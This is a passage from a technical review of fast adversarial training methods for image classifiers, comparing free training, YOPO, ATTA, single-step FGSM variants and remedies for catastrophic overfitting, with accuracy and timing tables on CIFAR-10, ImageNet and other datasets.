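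| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

On CIFAR-100, free training with m = 8 had higher clean accuracy than seven-step PGD training (62.1% against 59.9%) and higher robust accuracy (25.9% against 22.8%).

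The larger gain was on ImageNet, where adversarial training had needed clusters of dozens of GPUs or more. Shafahi and colleagues trained a 50-layer network in about two days on one machine with four P100 GPUs. With a budget of 2/255 and m = 4, it correctly classified 64.4% of clean images and 43.4% of images under a 50-step attack. For an ordinarily trained network, the figures were 76.0% and 0.05%.

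Raising m lowers clean accuracy for two reasons. First, the attack gets stronger, which brings the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Second, the network makes m updates in a row on the same few images and returns to each image less often, so it may forget what it learned from the others. To isolate this second effect, Shafahi and colleagues replayed mini-batches in training without an attack. Accuracy dropped slightly for small m and drastically for large m. But even at m = 16 it was above the 87.25% of seven-step PGD training, so replay alone can't explain the 83.94% with the attack at m = 10. Replay probably matters more on ImageNet. Going from m = 4 to m = 8 lowered clean accuracy to 58.1% and robust accuracy to 40.0%, whereas the trade-off alone would have raised robust accuracy.

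In other comparisons, PGD training gave higher accuracy than free training. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, two-step PGD training was about four points more accurate on clean images and 4.5 points more accurate under attack, but took 3.5 times as long. Free training of a 152-layer network closed nearly all of that gap in less time than PGD needed for the 50-layer network. When Wong and colleagues used a faster training schedule for both methods on CIFAR-10, free training took 21 minutes and PGD took 69. PGD's accuracy was about four points higher both on clean images (82.5% versus 78.4%) and under attack (50.7% versus 46.2%).

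### YOPO: attacking through the first layer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, reuse a gradient within a single attack. (They are a different group from the one behind TRADES.) Their method, YOPO, starts from the fact that a perturbation affects the loss only through the first layer. By the chain rule, the input gradient is therefore a product of two factors:

∇_δ L = p · ∇_δ f₀(x + δ)

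Here f₀ is the first layer, and p is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output. Computing p is almost all the work because it involves every other layer. YOPO computes p in a full pass, then holds it fixed for n attack steps that each run only the first layer. It repeats this process m times. YOPO-5-3, for example, computes p five times and takes three attack steps with each, for a total of 15 steps.

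The full passes also produce weight gradients, which YOPO adds up for a single update at the end of the mini-batch. Zhang and colleagues count m full passes per update. The method used above for PGD counts m + 1, because the last weight gradient requires a pass at the finished perturbation. On that count, YOPO-5-3 takes 6 full passes and ten-step PGD takes 11.

The benefit of the inner steps depends on the first layer. If it only computes weighted sums, its derivative is the same everywhere, so with p fixed all n steps point in the same direction. Three steps of 2/255 then have the same effect as one step of 6/255. The inner loop can change direction only if the first layer also includes a nonlinearity such as ReLU.

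Zhang and colleagues report these results for a wide network on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step PGD | 90.07% | 39.18% | 1,134 |
| Five-step PGD | 89.65% | 43.85% | 1,574 |
| Ten-step PGD | 87.30% | 47.04% | 2,713 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.29% | 47.00% | 667 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 87.27% | 43.04% | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.70% | 47.98% | 476 |

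Training with YOPO-5-3 was 5.7 times as fast as with ten-step PGD, and the resulting models were about as accurate. Faster epochs account for a factor of 2.2, since an epoch took about 12 minutes with YOPO and 26 with PGD. The other factor of 2.6 comes from training for 40 epochs with YOPO and 105 with PGD. Zhang and colleagues argue that YOPO needs fewer epochs because every full pass contributes to the weight update, but PGD might not have needed all 105 either.

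Their experiment with the TRADES loss is a fairer test, since both versions ran for 105 epochs. YOPO-3-4 cut the time from 633 minutes to 259, a factor of 2.4, as expected from 5 passes instead of 12. Accuracy rose from 86.1% to 87.8% on clean images and from 44.5% to 46.1% under PGD. Another team, whose method is described next, could not get this version to converge using the published code.

Zhang and colleagues describe free training as YOPO with n = 1, except that free training updates the weights after every replay. They consider this a flaw when training uses momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, because momentum built up within one mini-batch leads to overfitting. Shafahi and colleagues replied that YOPO's tests had used a wider network and larger mini-batches, both of which increase robustness. With the same network and batch size, free training with m = 10 reached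 48.03% and YOPO reached 47.98%. The two methods therefore seem equally robust, and YOPO's advantage is speed.

### ATTA: keeping perturbations between epochs

Free training and YOPO both finish with one mini-batch before moving to the next. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, tested whether a perturbation would still work an epoch later, when training returns to the same image. They attacked saved copies of a network from the three preceding epochs and tested the resulting perturbations on the current network. On a scale where 1 means no loss of strength, these perturbations scored above 0.93. Perturbations made on separately trained networks scored lower.

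An attack can continue from one epoch to the next. On CIFAR-10, one step per epoch for ten epochs raised the loss as much as 12 PGD steps from scratch. On MNIST, one step per epoch for 40 epochs raised it as much as 35 PGD steps. Zheng and colleagues' training method, ATTA, accumulates attack steps across epochs in this way.

Random crops and flips get in the way. Training programs usually add a border to each image, cut out a random window and sometimes mirror it, so that the network sees a slightly different picture every time. A perturbation saved from one window does not line up with the next. ATTA solves this by storing perturbations on the full, bordered image:

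1. Load the stored image, which includes the perturbation from earlier epochs.
2. Crop and flip it at random, and record how.
3. Take K attack steps from there, staying within the budget around the clean image.
4. Update the weights on the result.
5. Undo the flip and crop, and write the new perturbation back to the stored image.

A CIFAR-10 image is 32 × 32 pixels, or 40 × 40 with its border. If this epoch's window is four pixels lower and two pixels further right than last epoch's, the two windows overlap in a region of 28 × 30 pixels, or 82% of each window. The remaining pixels in the new window have an older perturbation or none.

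With one attack step per epoch, the realignment made a large difference:

| Crops and flips | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.53% | 41.64% |
| Random, perturbations not realigned | 91.65% | 42.55% |
| Random, perturbations realigned | 85.71% | 50.96% |

Two further details help the perturbations stay useful from one epoch to the next. The weights change quickly early in training, so ATTA discards all perturbations every ten epochs on CIFAR-10 and starts again from small random ones. When training with TRADES, it attacks the loss on the correct label instead of the network's prediction for the clean image, because that prediction shifts from epoch to epoch. This raised robust accuracy from 52.1% to 54.5%.

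ATTA needs extra storage. At four bytes per number, the bordered CIFAR-10 training set takes about 1 GB. ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, at the common size of 224 × 224 pixels and without borders, would take about 770 GB, far more than a GPU's memory. Zheng and colleagues still ran ATTA on ImageNet, with two steps per epoch and a budget of 2/255. Its accuracy under a 50-step attack matched that of free training (43.6% against 43.4%), but its clean accuracy was lower (60.7% against 64.4%). The run took 97 hours on a single GPU.

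On CIFAR-10, one-step ATTA took 134 minutes and ten-step PGD took 2,027, which makes ATTA 15 times as fast. Ten-step ATTA took 690 minutes, so taking one step instead of ten accounts for a factor of about five. The remaining factor of about three probably comes from ATTA's 40-epoch schedule and different code. On MNIST, the speedup came from taking fewer steps, since ATTA with 40 steps was slightly slower than PGD with 40. One-step ATTA was 13 times as fast as PGD and just as robust, at 96.3%.

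On CIFAR-10, the accuracy lead of one-step ATTA over ten-step PGD training also shrinks under a stronger attack, from 3.9 points against a 20-step attack to 1.4 points (48.2% versus 46.8%) against a 100-step attack.

### Does the perturbation have to come from the same image?

Free training starts each new mini-batch from the previous one's perturbations, which were computed for different images. Wong and colleagues doubted that these perturbations were useful and tested them as starting points for FGSM. Robust accuracy was 42.4%, slightly below the 44% they got by starting from random noise, so they concluded that the important thing is to start from a point other than the clean image.

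*Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared more starting points for FGSM in 110-epoch training runs on CIFAR-10. It also tested a penalty on any difference between the network's predictions at the starting point and at the finished adversarial example. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for the best checkpoint of each run.

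| Starting point | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 37.07% | 46.80% |
| Previous mini-batch | 43.30% | 47.47% |
| Same image, previous epoch | 43.39% | 47.94% |
| Same image, running average over all epochs | 43.99% | 49.00% |

Perturbations from other images did almost as well as those from the same image. Without the penalty, all the stored perturbations clearly beat random noise, which seems to contradict Wong and colleagues. Training length may explain the difference. Wong and colleagues trained for only 12 minutes, whereas in Jia and colleagues' longer runs the random-start network lost all its robustness before training ended. With the penalty, the network did not collapse, and stored perturbations lost most of their advantage. The best combination took 73 minutes and was as robust (48.7%) as a PGD-trained network that took 265 minutes. Free training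 reached 42.2% in the same tests.

Perturbations from the previous mini-batch work nearly as well as those from the previous epoch, so there is little reason to store them for a whole data set. Jia and colleagues avoided this storage on ImageNet by using only the previous mini-batch. With a budget of 4/255, they reached 34.9% accuracy under a 50-step attack after 64 hours of training, compared with 33.1% after 128 hours for free training. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) also carries perturbations from batch to batch for this reason. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) returns to random starts, which need no stored perturbations, and reports comparable robustness with a suitable step size.

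*Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024), however, followed 1,000 film reviews through training and found that 77% to 97% of the entries in a review's perturbation kept their sign from one epoch to the next, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Its method keeps the old signs and draws new sizes at random.

### What recent methods reuse

*MemLoss*, from 2025, stores each image's adversarial example from the previous epoch and gives it more weight in the loss if the network still gets it wrong. This is meant to stop the network from forgetting old attacks as it learns to resist new ones. It doesn't shorten the attack, which still runs ten new PGD steps. On CIFAR-100, adding this term to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 54.3% to 56.8% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 22.0% to 24.2%. The old examples don't have to be generated again, but the network has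 to run on them, which adds about one pass to each update.

*SORA*, from 2026, carries over a single number. It attacks in one step from a random start and, like free training, extends the backward run of the weight update to the input. This gives a second input gradient, g′, at the attacked image, to compare with the gradient g that the attack used:

v = sign(g) · g′ / Σ|gᵢ|

If the gradient has not changed along the way, v is 1. The more the loss curves, the lower v tends to be. The method keeps a running average of v and limits the step size for the next mini-batch to 0.02 / (1 − v), or twice the budget if that is smaller. With a budget of 8/255, a v of 0.5 gives a limit of about 10/255, and any v above 0.68 gives the maximum of 16/255.

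On CIFAR-10, the limit stayed at its maximum for almost all of training, so the reused gradient had little effect. On PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, the gradient kept adjusting the limit, and removing this adjustment cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%.

### How old can a gradient or perturbation be?

The methods differ in what they keep and in how much the network changes before they use it again.

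| Method | What it reuses | Age when used | Passes per weight update | What it stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Input gradient from the weight update | One weight update | 1 | Perturbations for one mini-batch |
| YOPO-m-n | Gradient at the first layer's output | Up to n − 1 attack steps, same weights | m + 1 | Gradients for one mini-batch |
| ATTA, K steps | The image's own perturbation | One epoch | K + 1 | A bordered copy of the training set |
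| FGSM from the previous mini-batch | Other images' perturbations | One weight update | 2 | Perturbations for one mini-batch |
| SORA | An estimate of how much the loss bends | A running average over recent updates | 2 | One number |

The number of weight updates since a perturbation or gradient was computed is a poor guide to how well it still works. With mini-batches of 128, ATTA reuses CIFAR-10 perturbations that are about 390 updates old, and they keep most of their effect. YOPO computes its gradient with the current weights, but the gradient can be out of date after a few attack steps because the perturbation has changed. YOPO-3-5 and YOPO-5-3 both take 15 attack steps, but YOPO-3-5, which recomputes p only three times, was five points less robust. Its robust accuracy was 43.0%, about the same as that of PGD with five new gradients.

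A stored perturbation can also fail because training adapts to it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses an adversary in a method for explaining what a language model's weights do. The adversary tries to make a reconstruction of the model fail, taking three steps per batch and continuing from where it stopped on the previous one. The paper calls this efficient "but not principled", since training could trap the adversary at a weak local peak, where its loss would no longer be informative. For evaluation, the paper therefore starts a new attack on every batch and uses more steps.

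## Can a single attack step replace many?

The simplest way to reduce the attack's computation is to stop after one step, so that each weight update needs only two passes. In the first large trial, Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on one-step examples from ImageNet, but this failed to protect it against multi-step attacks. With perturbations of up to 16/255, the network classified 73.9% of one-step examples correctly, up from 29.5% without adversarial training. Its accuracy fell to 1.5% against an attack that took 20 small steps towards the least likely label, barely above the 0.7% of an ordinarily trained network. Against a second multi-step attack, which raised the loss on the correct label, it did slightly worse than the ordinary network (23.2% against 25.9%).

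They also tried training on multi-step examples, but this took a lot of computation and didn't make the network robust. They suspected that multi-step training would need much larger networks. Mądry and colleagues got it to work on CIFAR-10 a year later, and one-step training came to be seen as useless.

### Label leaking

One-step training also produced suspiciously high accuracy on attacked images. Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained on FGSM examples classified FGSM examples correctly much more often than clean images, which they called *label leaking*. FGSM computes its gradient from the correct label, so the perturbation carries information about that label, and a network can learn to recognise the perturbation instead of the object.

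In the logistic example, the perturbation reveals the label, because FGSM adds (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2) to every input labelled +1 and (0.2, −0.2, 0.2) to every input labelled −1. A linear classifier can't exploit this because each pattern pushes its score the wrong way, but a deep network could detect the first pattern and predict +1 whenever it is present. In deep networks the perturbation depends on the image as well as the label, but Kurakin and colleagues believe that one-step perturbations are still simple enough to recognise.

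The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label, and also when it took many steps, probably because multi-step perturbations are more varied. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise against testing robustness with ordinary FGSM and suggest replacing the correct label with the network's top prediction. They also re-examined Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network and found that it leaked at most 79 labels on 10,000 test digits, which had gone unnoticed because errors caused by the attack were far more numerous.

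Label leaking does not explain the failure against multi-step attacks, because the network that scored 1.5% had trained on examples generated without using the correct label. Those examples were aimed at the least likely label.

### Starting from a random point

Wong and colleagues revived one-step training in 2020 with a small change to FGSM:

δ₀ = a random value between −ε and ε for each input value

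δ = clip( δ₀ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ₀, y)) )

The attack starts at a random point within the budget and takes one step of size α. "Clip" is the same projection as in PGD. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts. The last column of the table, calculated from the formula, gives the share of input values that end up exactly at the budget's limit, ignoring the limits of the brightness scale.

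| Start | Step size (α) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Values at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 50% |
| Random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 63% |
| Random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 100% |

Both versions that failed push every value to the limit, so the network never trains on smaller changes. Wong and colleagues conclude that the training examples need to cover the full range of allowed changes. This would also explain why an earlier random start, by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, was unreliable. It moved every value up or down by half the limit, then took a step of the same size, so each value changed by −ε, 0 or ε in total. On MNIST, ten training runs with that method averaged 35% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Wong and colleagues' version averaged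 86%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

A network trained against a weak attack might appear robust only because the test attack misses its weaknesses. To rule this out, Wong and colleagues trained two small MNIST networks and used an exact solver to determine whether any perturbation within a budget of 0.1 could change each answer. The solver proved that 96.8% of the FGSM-trained network's answers were correct and could not be changed, compared with 96.7% for the PGD-trained network. The solver is too slow for larger networks or budgets, so the evidence for CIFAR-10 comes from attacks alone.

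On ImageNet, with a budget of 2/255, one-step training took 12.1 hours and reached 60.9% clean accuracy and 43.4% accuracy under PGD. "Free" training took 52.2 hours to reach the same robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was higher, at 64.4%. The comparison of times favours the one-step method because it ran for only 15 epochs, used smaller images early in training and did part of the arithmetic at lower precision. Lower precision alone cut the time for "free" training to 38.8 hours.

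### Two savings in one table

Most of the speedup in the common comparison between Wong and colleagues' fastest CIFAR-10 runs and the original PGD training comes from the faster schedule, which speeds up PGD too.

| Training | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD, original code | 205 | 87.30% | 45.80% | 4,966 |
| Seven-step PGD, fast schedule | 40 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |
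| One step from a random start, fast schedule | 30 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |

Training was 72 times as fast in the second row as in the first, without using fewer attack steps. The rows differ in network, learning rate, numerical precision and test attack, so their accuracies are not directly comparable. The original network's 45.80% comes from a weaker test.

Training was 5.7 times as fast in the third row as in the second. Cutting the attack from seven steps to one sped it up by a factor of about 4.2, and training for 30 epochs instead of 40 accounts for the rest. Together, these changes lowered robust accuracy by 4.6 points, although clean accuracy rose by 1.4 points.

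The advantage shrinks further if both methods only have to reach the same robustness. To reach 45% under PGD, one-step training needed 15 epochs and 6.3 minutes, while PGD training needed 17.5 minutes, 2.8 times as long.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The zeros in Wong and colleagues' results come from a sudden collapse that they named *catastrophic overfitting*. A network becomes steadily more robust for several epochs, then loses all its robustness to PGD within an epoch or two. It still resists the one-step attack used in training, so the training metrics don't reveal the collapse.

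*SORA* reports results for a CIFAR-10 network that collapsed during training with plain FGSM, which starts from the clean image. The network was 38% accurate on FGSM examples with a budget of 3/255 and 91% accurate at 5/255, so the larger change did less harm. PGD with a budget of 3/255 cut its accuracy to 0.2%. The loss rises to a peak along the attack's direction and then falls again. FGSM steps over the peak to where the loss is low, while PGD's smaller steps can find the peak.

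Once this happens, the training attack no longer produces harmful examples. Training on its examples is then much like training on clean images and does little to restore the network's robustness. The accuracies can also look like label leaking. One of *SORA*'s wide networks, trained from random starts, was 84% accurate on clean images, 92% accurate on FGSM examples and 0% accurate under AutoAttack.

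Wong and colleagues detect the collapse by running a five-step PGD attack on one mini-batch of training images after each epoch. If accuracy suddenly drops, they stop and keep the earlier network. This raised the robust accuracy of plain FGSM training from 0% to 38.9%, but stopping so early left clean accuracy at 71%.

### Remedies

GradAlign, which Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion proposed in 2020, tries to keep the loss close to linear within the budget. As You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, describe it, the method rewards similarity between the input gradient at the clean image and at a random point nearby. Written as a penalty, this is:

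λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

Here η is a random perturbation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the logistic example, the two input gradients always point in the same direction, so the cosine is 1 and the penalty is zero. When the two gradients are at right angles, the penalty is λ. The penalty contains gradients, so training requires differentiating a gradient, which makes every update much slower.

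N-FGSM, from 2022, changes only the noise, drawing the starting point from a range wider than the budget, typically −2ε to 2ε. It then takes a step of size ε and does not clip the result. With a budget of 8/255, each value ends up between 8/255 against the gradient's direction and 24/255 along it. The average is 8/255 along the gradient, compared with 6.9/255 for Wong and colleagues' best version. Half the values exceed the budget, so the network trains on larger changes than it has to resist in testing. The method adds almost no computation.

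Like TRADES, other methods penalise differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, but they use only one attack step. The penalty raises the loss if the network detects attacked images and processes them differently. NuAT, for example, collects the output differences for a whole mini-batch in a matrix and penalises its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values.

You and Lee derive a penalty of this kind from the adversarial loss itself. Let z be the network's scores for the clean image, z′ its scores for the attacked image and g the gradient of the clean loss with respect to z. The usual classification loss is convex in the scores, and its curvature is never more than ½, so the adversarial loss can be at most:

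L(θ, x, y) + (z′ − z) · g + ¼ · ‖z′ − z‖²

The first term is the clean loss. The second estimates how much the change in the scores raises the loss, and the third penalises any change in them. In the earlier two-label case, an attack lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.8 to 0.4. If the two scores always add up to zero, the terms are 0.223, 0.358 and 0.401. Their sum is 0.983, slightly above the true adversarial loss of 0.916. Because the bound overestimates the loss, one version of the method starts with it and gradually shifts to the ordinary adversarial loss. The bound makes existing one-step methods more robust, according to You and Lee.

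None of the established remedies works in all cases. *SORA* compares them on several data sets and networks, using the settings earlier papers recommended. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. PathMNIST is the collection of medical images on which *SORA*'s step-size rule mattered most.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 18-layer network | CIFAR-10, wide 28-layer network | PathMNIST, 18-layer network |
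|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the clean image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| One step from a random start | 42.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| GradAlign | 42.5% | 43.6% | 0.8% |
| NuAT | 45.9% | 7.1% | 10.4% |
| N-FGSM | 44.0% | 45.3% | 1.9% |
| SORA | 43.8% | 45.0% | 35.5% |
| Two-step PGD | 42.3% | 42.7% | 40.8% |
| Ten-step PGD | 46.2% | 47.2% | 50.7% |

A random start was enough for the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 but not for the wider one. NuAT had the highest accuracy of the one-step methods on the 18-layer network but almost no accuracy on the wider network. On PathMNIST, SORA was the only one-step method in the table that stayed reasonably robust, and it was 15 points behind ten-step PGD.

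Tuning did not solve the problem. Halving N-FGSM's step size raised its accuracy on PathMNIST under ten-step PGD from 19% to 37%, but lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 49% to 40%. GradAlign reached only 9% on PathMNIST with the best of five penalty strengths.

Two-step PGD is a low-compute alternative that deserves more attention than it usually gets. It takes three passes per update instead of two, and it did not collapse in any of these tests. On PathMNIST it was five points more robust than SORA. On CIFAR-10 it was up to 2.6 points less robust than N-FGSM, but its clean accuracy was nearly five points higher on both networks.

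### The collapse in slow motion

Most training programs measure robustness once per epoch, which is too seldom to show how it collapses. Pan retrained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and saved its weights every 100 mini-batches, then every 25. The network's robustness collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in each of three runs. The drop took about 75 mini-batches, a fifth of an epoch.

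Within 100 mini-batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Images that the network had classified by the narrowest margins lost their robustness first. Over the 200 to 300 mini-batches before accuracy under PGD fell, the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack dropped from 0.79 to 0.32.

Pan also saved a running average of the weights, which changes slowly because each update adds only 0.05% of the new weights:

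average ← 0.9995 × average + 0.0005 × current weights

The 75 mini-batches of the collapse therefore make up less than 4% of the average. The averaged network's accuracy under PGD stayed between 44% and 46% throughout. Pan then measured the training loss at points along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, generating new adversarial examples at each point. On the lines that ended at collapsed weights, robustness fell by 69% to 77%, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. Pan concludes that this movement of the weights barely affects the loss, so training does not reverse it.

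Pan's program therefore uses the robustness test it already runs on validation images after each epoch to detect and reverse a collapse. If accuracy under ten-step PGD has dropped more than 8 points below its best so far, the program replaces the weights with their running average and continues training. In healthy runs accuracy never dropped by more than 6.5 points, and at the start of a collapse it always dropped by at least 9.6. In one run with the 8-point threshold, final accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.61%. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, when the average had also deteriorated, and final accuracy was 7.94%.

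The method averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack over four runs on CIFAR-10. Besides the reset, it also penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images. Resetting gave only 38.34% with plain FGSM, whose average drifts along with the weights. A run of the full method took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the best two-pass methods and about two hours for PGD.

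The evidence that resetting prevents collapse is weaker than the average suggests. Two of the four runs collapsed to about 7.5% without resets, and none collapsed when the program could reset the weights, but it did so in only one run. The other run that had collapsed before reached 50.40% without a reset, so resetting can't have saved it. Pan notes that small changes to the program can alter which runs collapse. A separate test provides stronger evidence, since resetting the weights at a fixed epoch, with no monitoring, rescued the run that had needed resets and took it to 49.99%.

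### Competing explanations

*SORA* attributes the collapse to the fixed size of the attack's step. If every training example lies at the same distance from its clean image, the network can learn to resist only changes of that size. The results at different budgets fit this explanation well, as do the failures Wong and colleagues saw when perturbations always reached the limit. As a warning signal, *SORA* uses the cosine between the two input gradients that its method already compares. In one run, this cosine began to fall about 50 mini-batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD diverged.

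However, keeping the step from overshooting the peak of the loss seems to protect more than varying the step size. SORA normally draws a random step size for each input value. On PathMNIST, removing this randomness lowered accuracy under PGD by only 0.2 points, far less than removing the rule that shortens the step when the loss curves more.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images so that the network learns to respond to the pattern instead of the picture. The researchers argue that one-step perturbations come to contain a trigger-like pattern for each class, and that part of the network specialises in recognising it. This extends the idea behind label leaking.

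To test this explanation, they added a term to the loss that pushes each perturbation away from the average perturbation for its class. With a large budget of 16/255, one-step training from random starts normally ended with 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the extra term, training did not collapse, and accuracy was 14.8%. The result supports their explanation, but the term may also have made the perturbations more varied, which should help if *SORA*'s account is right. Training a collapsed network further on clean images restored some robustness, but the collapse tended to return.

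These explanations are largely compatible. A network that responds to a class-wide pattern in the perturbation would have a low loss at the attack's usual distance and a higher loss at shorter distances, which is what *SORA* describes. Pan's study instead examines why training does not undo the change.

They disagree more clearly about the loss. If the network learns to infer the label from the perturbation, its training loss should fall noticeably, but Pan found no improvement. Pan's finding also differs from the observation behind You and Lee's method, that sudden changes in the loss often accompany the collapse. Pan's use of label smoothing may explain part of the difference. It sets the target probability for the correct label to about 64% instead of 100%. With ten classes, the lowest possible loss is then about 1.44, while assigning every class the same probability gives 2.30. A change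 of 7.5% near the middle of this range is about 0.14, or a sixth of the whole range. The collapse may therefore affect the loss more than the percentage suggests, and repeating the experiment without label smoothing would help settle the question.

### One-step methods under equal conditions

Papers on one-step training often use different networks, schedules and test attacks. To compare methods fairly, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty of them in one program, *FastAT Benchmark*. They used each method to train an 18-layer network for 100 epochs without extra data, and kept the version with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images. They ran each method three times with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Pan also co-developed LIET, which ranked near the top.

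The table shows selected results for CIFAR-10, with the standard deviation over the three runs after the ± sign.

| Method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 82.36% | 7,027 s |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 80.98% | 2,937 s |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 80.68% | 2,605 s |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64 ± 0.38% | 80.54% | 1,824 s |
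| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 79.39% | 5,612 s |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 78.59% | 1,941 s |
| "Free" training | 44.34 ± 0.17% | 75.20% | 1,979 s |
| PGD without averaged weights | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 85.35% | 6,954 s |
| One step from a random start | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 77.66% | 1,902 s |
| One step from the clean image | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 69.17% | 1,996 s |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 77.78% | 2,943 s |

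LIET, which removes information about the label during training, was half a point less robust than the better version of PGD and took 37% of the time. FGSM-RS-CS, which smooths changes in the loss as training proceeds, was nearly two points less robust and took 26% of the time. GradAlign still took four-fifths of PGD's time and was less robust than several faster methods.

Averaging the weights raised PGD's robust accuracy by six points and added about 1% to its training time. That gain is larger than most of the differences between the one-step methods. Pan and Yao state that they averaged the weights for every method, but they also list PGD without averaging. The fair comparison is therefore with the averaged version of PGD. Many one-step methods would appear to beat the unaveraged version outright, partly because their own weights were averaged.

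Choosing the best checkpoint from each run also hides collapses. Plain FGSM reached 37% in this benchmark but 0% in *SORA*'s tests, probably because the benchmark's code kept averaged weights from before the collapse affected them.

The training times are imprecise, so differences of about 10% may mean nothing. LIET took 2,605 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 2,344 on CIFAR-100, although both data sets have the same number of images of the same size. FGSM-RS-CS also finished faster than plain FGSM, even though it requires more computation in each update.

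Tiny-ImageNet is a harder test, with larger images and more classes than CIFAR-10. It also shows the differences in memory more clearly.

| Method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIET | 19.88 ± 0.09% | 11,463 s | 4.6 GB |
| PGD with averaged weights | 19.77 ± 0.16% | 28,573 s | 4.6 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 19.55 ± 0.11% | 11,200 s | 18.6 GB |
| N-FGSM | 18.79 ± 0.08% | 8,163 s | 4.6 GB |
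| FGSM-RS-CS | 18.74 ± 0.11% | 10,000 s | 6.6 GB |
| GradAlign | 17.87 ± 0.19% | 35,944 s | 6.8 GB |
| One step from the clean image | 14.87 ± 3.77% | 8,109 s | 4.6 GB |
| "Free" training | 13.51 ± 0.12% | 8,293 s | 4.6 GB |
| NuAT | 10.20 ± 0.44% | 15,309 s | 6.6 GB |

LIET matched PGD's robustness in 40% of the time and used no more memory. FGSM-PGI, one of Jia and colleagues' methods that start from stored perturbations, was almost as robust but needed four times the memory. N-FGSM came within a point of PGD in 29% of the time. GradAlign took longer than PGD, which defeats the purpose of using a single step. NuAT fell from second place on CIFAR-10 to last in this table. Pan traced a similar failure on this data set to the strength of the nuclear-norm penalty, which had to be much weaker than on CIFAR-10.

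Pan's own method reached 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet, above both LIET and PGD. But Pan chose penalty strengths for each data set by comparing accuracy under AutoAttack, apparently on the test images, which would make the final figures slightly too high.

### What three runs of a small network can show

Three runs are enough to estimate an average if their results are close. The half-point gap between LIET and PGD on CIFAR-10 is about four times its standard error, so it is probably real for this network and schedule. The 0.11-point gap between NuAT and LIET is smaller than its standard error, so the benchmark doesn't show which is better.

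An average is much less informative for a method that sometimes collapses. ELLE, which penalises curvature in the loss, averaged 32% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25 points. These figures would fit two runs at about 47% and one at about 3%. A single run would be unlikely to produce a network with accuracy near 32%.

Three successful runs also do little to rule out a collapse in the fourth. A method that collapses in 20% of runs will still succeed three times in a row 51% of the time. With 95% confidence, three successes rule out only collapse rates above 63%, and Pan's four successes rule out only rates above 53%. Measuring a failure rate of a few per cent would take dozens of runs, which would be practical on CIFAR-10 because training times are short.

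The benchmark's networks all have 18 layers, and *SORA* shows that results from them may reveal little about other networks. One-step training from a random start dropped from 42% to 0% with a wider network. With a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, even plain FGSM did not collapse and came within 0.3 points of two-step PGD under AutoAttack. With the same kind of transformer on PathMNIST, plain FGSM did collapse, reaching 8% compared with 43% for two-step PGD. The data and the network both matter, so a method's success on CIFAR-10 with a small network is weak evidence that it will work elsewhere.

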